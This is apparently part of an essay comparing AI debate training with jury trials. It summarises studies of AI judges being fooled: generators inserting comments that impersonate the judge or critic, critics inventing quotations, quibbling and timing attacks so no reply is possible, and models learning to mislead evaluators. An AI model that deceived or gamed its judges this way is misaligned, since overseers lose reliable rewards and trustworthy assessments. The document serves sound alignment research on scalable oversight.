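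Training can also teach a model to exploit people's weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that a model trained on an imperfect measure of quality learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. Training on whether answers were correct had fewer side effects. These models had no opponent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic would have protected the evaluators.

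### A critic that protects the judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Their debates worked as follows:

1. A generator writes a solution to a competition mathematics question.
2. A critic reads the solution and argues that the answer is wrong.
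3. A weaker model, the debate judge, reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is right. If six votes go to the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both the generator and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. On its own, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the questions. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

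For comparison, they trained one generator without a critic and another with the correct answers as its reward:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, but that is only two percentage points. The reported odds that debate was better are too high because the researchers treated several attempts at the same question as independent.

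More importantly, without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising after accuracy peaked, while its answers got worse. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the missing critic, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the generator kept its accuracy. People who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that stays safe if training continues past that point.

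#### Why the critic needed a word limit

The blog post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes preliminary runs without a word limit. The critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every question, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, and accuracy was similar under all three.

A 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. In the pump debate, a critic could easily quote the log entry for 8 January and name the condition it breaks, but might not have enough words to explain to a layperson why replacing the pumps with identical ones doesn't repair the sale. Carro and colleagues limited turns to 100 words for a different reason, to keep human judges' attention.

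The critic pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but even with a limit it also quibbled over the wording of questions and used bold type and capitals to demand a verdict. The blog post compares the critic's role to that of a "highly motivated defense attorney" and accepts that the critic may lie. After training, the developers would keep only the generator's first answer, so they care about the critic only for its effect on that answer.

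The protection also depended on the judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its replies to under 50 words, debaters fooled it sooner. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply to the critic restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge, although the generator also resorted to capitals and accusations.

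### Why a similar experiment went worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's answers improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the set-up. They used more capable models and harder questions than Wells and colleagues, whose model could already solve most of their questions. Wells and colleagues also restricted the length of its reasoning, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. These differences could matter because a critic who faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, and can win more only by making them up.

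Length may matter too. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens a turn (roughly 500 to 600 words), several times Kenton and colleagues' limit. In one version, their critic also spoke last, and it learned to approve the solution at first and condemn it once the generator could no longer reply. The two experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference decided the outcome. Repeating the Wells experiment with a 100-word limit would be an easy first test of whether length mattered.

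### How fast a judge gives way

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how long it takes to fool AI judges when there is no critic. The study trained two small models on school mathematics problems against various judges that were not updated during training, in 12 pairings. Wang called a judge half fooled once its rate of accepting wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%.

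The weakest judges reached that point in about 20 training steps, or fewer than 1,300 answers at 64 answers a step. The strongest judge reached it after roughly 90 steps against one model and an estimated 190 against the other. In one pairing, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing produced a detectable gain in accuracy.

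The errors were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. For example, the strongest judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out the numbers 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

Better judges took longer to fool and were fooled less deeply. But judges of similar size from three model families ended up between 37% and 85% fooled, so a designer can't rely on size alone. Wang's models were small, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. A modern judge might take much longer to fool, but these results show how quickly a fixed judge can fail when nobody argues back.

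Ordinary tests may not show which judge will hold up when other models train against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges that reasoned before deciding scored only a little better than judges that didn't, once both had been fine-tuned for the task. Those scores did not reflect how well the judges worked in that training. A designer may still be able to predict a judge's first failure. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin usually did so from how often a model already produced each trick and how often the trick worked on the judge.

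#### Answering before looking

Courts tell jurors to keep an open mind until they have heard everything, but it may be safer for an AI judge in training to form a view before it hears the arguments. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts after suppressing its reasoning so that it made many mistakes. During training, the share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

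When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that does this approves a wrong answer only after independently making the same mistake.

The remedy works only if the judge can usually solve the problem, which rules it out for the questions that most need debate. It might still work for small parts of a debate. For example, the judge in the pump case could read the log entry and write down what it shows before reading either debater's account of it.

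### Don't courts face repeat players too?

A defender of the comparison could reply that barristers, prosecutors and expert witnesses also practise on juries for decades. In the United States, lawyers can reject some potential jurors, and wealthy clients hire consultants who test arguments on mock juries. Carro and colleagues quote the maxim "The case is won or lost in jury selection", which suggests that lawyers take the choice of jurors seriously.

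The reply is partly convincing. If jargon or a confident manner sways most people, lawyers have had plenty of time to notice, so jury research already describes lay judges facing skilled persuaders.

But lawyers are slow to learn what persuades juries. A barrister who tried four cases a year would need about 300 years to get as many verdicts as there were answers in Wang's fastest runs. An English jury also gives no reasons, so the barrister can't tell which part of a three-month case persuaded it. The next jury is made up of different people, whereas a frozen AI judge keeps the same weaknesses.

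Changing the judge regularly would make AI debate more like a court. It would help against one judge's quirks, but not against mistakes that most judges share. In Zhou's experiment, training raised the model's own acceptance of wrong answers from 65% to 91%. Acceptance also rose from 48% to 57% for a judge from a second model family, and from 76% to 92% for a judge from a third. A panel of three judges that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

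### Duties that the reward overrides

An accountant who lies on oath can go to prison, and a barrister who knowingly misleads the court can lose the right to practise. These penalties are rarely imposed for a slanted opinion, but they give jurors some reason to trust a plain statement of fact.

An AI debater has only the duties that its training enforces. Kenton and colleagues told most of their critics to act as an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. These critics often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did and behaved just like a critic whose instructions were openly adversarial. Training also overrode bad instructions. A generator told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead, because that earned more reward.

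Jurors' trust in experts is therefore a poor guide to how far a debate judge should trust a debater. However, a debate protocol can enforce a narrow duty, such as quoting accurately, more consistently than a court can. Software can check every quotation in every debate and penalise the false ones, while perjury is rarely prosecuted.

### The tilt towards acquittal

Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A jury that thinks the defendant is guilty with probability *p* should then convict only if

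*p* > 10 × (1 − *p*)

which means *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. If both mistakes are equally bad, as in most debate experiments, the threshold is 50%.

In 100 cases where the evidence makes guilt 80% likely, a jury that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt acquits everyone, including about 80 guilty people, as that standard requires. A debate judge who answered "guilty" every time would be right in about 80 cases. So if an aid lowers the conviction rate in a mock trial, that is weak evidence of whether it would make a debate judge more accurate. Studies that test understanding, or that have a legally correct answer, provide better evidence.

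Designers of AI debate may sometimes want to build in a bias of their own toward one side. The Google DeepMind team describe their protocol as conservative because the generator's solution has to withstand a critic that has already read it. That makes sense if accepting a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one.

### Answers that researchers know

Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was right, and the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) notes that legal data "rarely contains ground truth". AI debate is easier to check, because researchers can test a protocol on questions with known answers and discard it if it fails.

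This advantage holds only for questions whose answers people already know. Kenton and colleagues could tell that their judge had become less reliable only because mathematics problems have answers to check against. Whether a finance director was dishonest is a matter of judgement, and they warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder for a judge to detect on questions of that kind.

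### Equal opponents, unequal judge

In a fraud trial, the richer side can hire a more experienced barrister and a more persuasive accountant. Two copies of one AI model have the same ability, so the verdict should depend less on who had the better advocate. This also favours debate, but one side can still have an advantage. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic saw the whole solution before attacking it.

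A debater that can identify the correct answer also isn't necessarily good at conveying it. The researchers used correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them.

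The greatest inequality may be between the debaters and everyone else. If the jurors in the pump trial can't follow the accountants, the court can find a third accountant who can, but an AI debater might make an argument that no human expert could check.

Researchers don't yet know how much a wide gap in ability between judge and debaters would matter. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Wang found some signs that the judge's quality matters more than the gap, but only one of the 12 pairings had a judge smaller than the model it was judging. Both experiments used fairly similar AI models as judges and debaters, which is very different from having a person judge a system that outperforms every expert.

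### Which courtroom findings survive training?

Evidence that lay judges have a weakness applies to AI debate better than evidence that they usually cope. If jargon can make an expert seem more credible, a debater with thousands of attempts will probably discover this and use it more skilfully. The Arizona jurors asked careful questions and the Jubilee Line jurors grasped their case, but this can't reassure us about people facing debaters that have learned what such jurors overlook. Training the debaters could also shrink or reverse any measured benefit of an aid, even if notes or a list of questions raised accuracy by ten points in a mock trial.

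Findings from trials hold up better in AI debate when they rest on checks that don't depend on the judge's impressions. However much the debaters have practised, a date can still be checked against the document. It also still helps to let opponents see and quote the same evidence, and to keep a record of what each debater said earlier. Debaters can still quote selectively, so these checks limit lies more than misleading arguments.

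The route to verdict doesn't fit fully into either of these groups. Software can ensure that the judge answers all four questions about the pumps, but not that the answers are right. Debaters trained against judges who use the list would probably learn to argue over the vaguest question. That is likely to be whether the company had a "genuine" reason to keep the pumps, because people can argue about that word for much longer than about a log entry.
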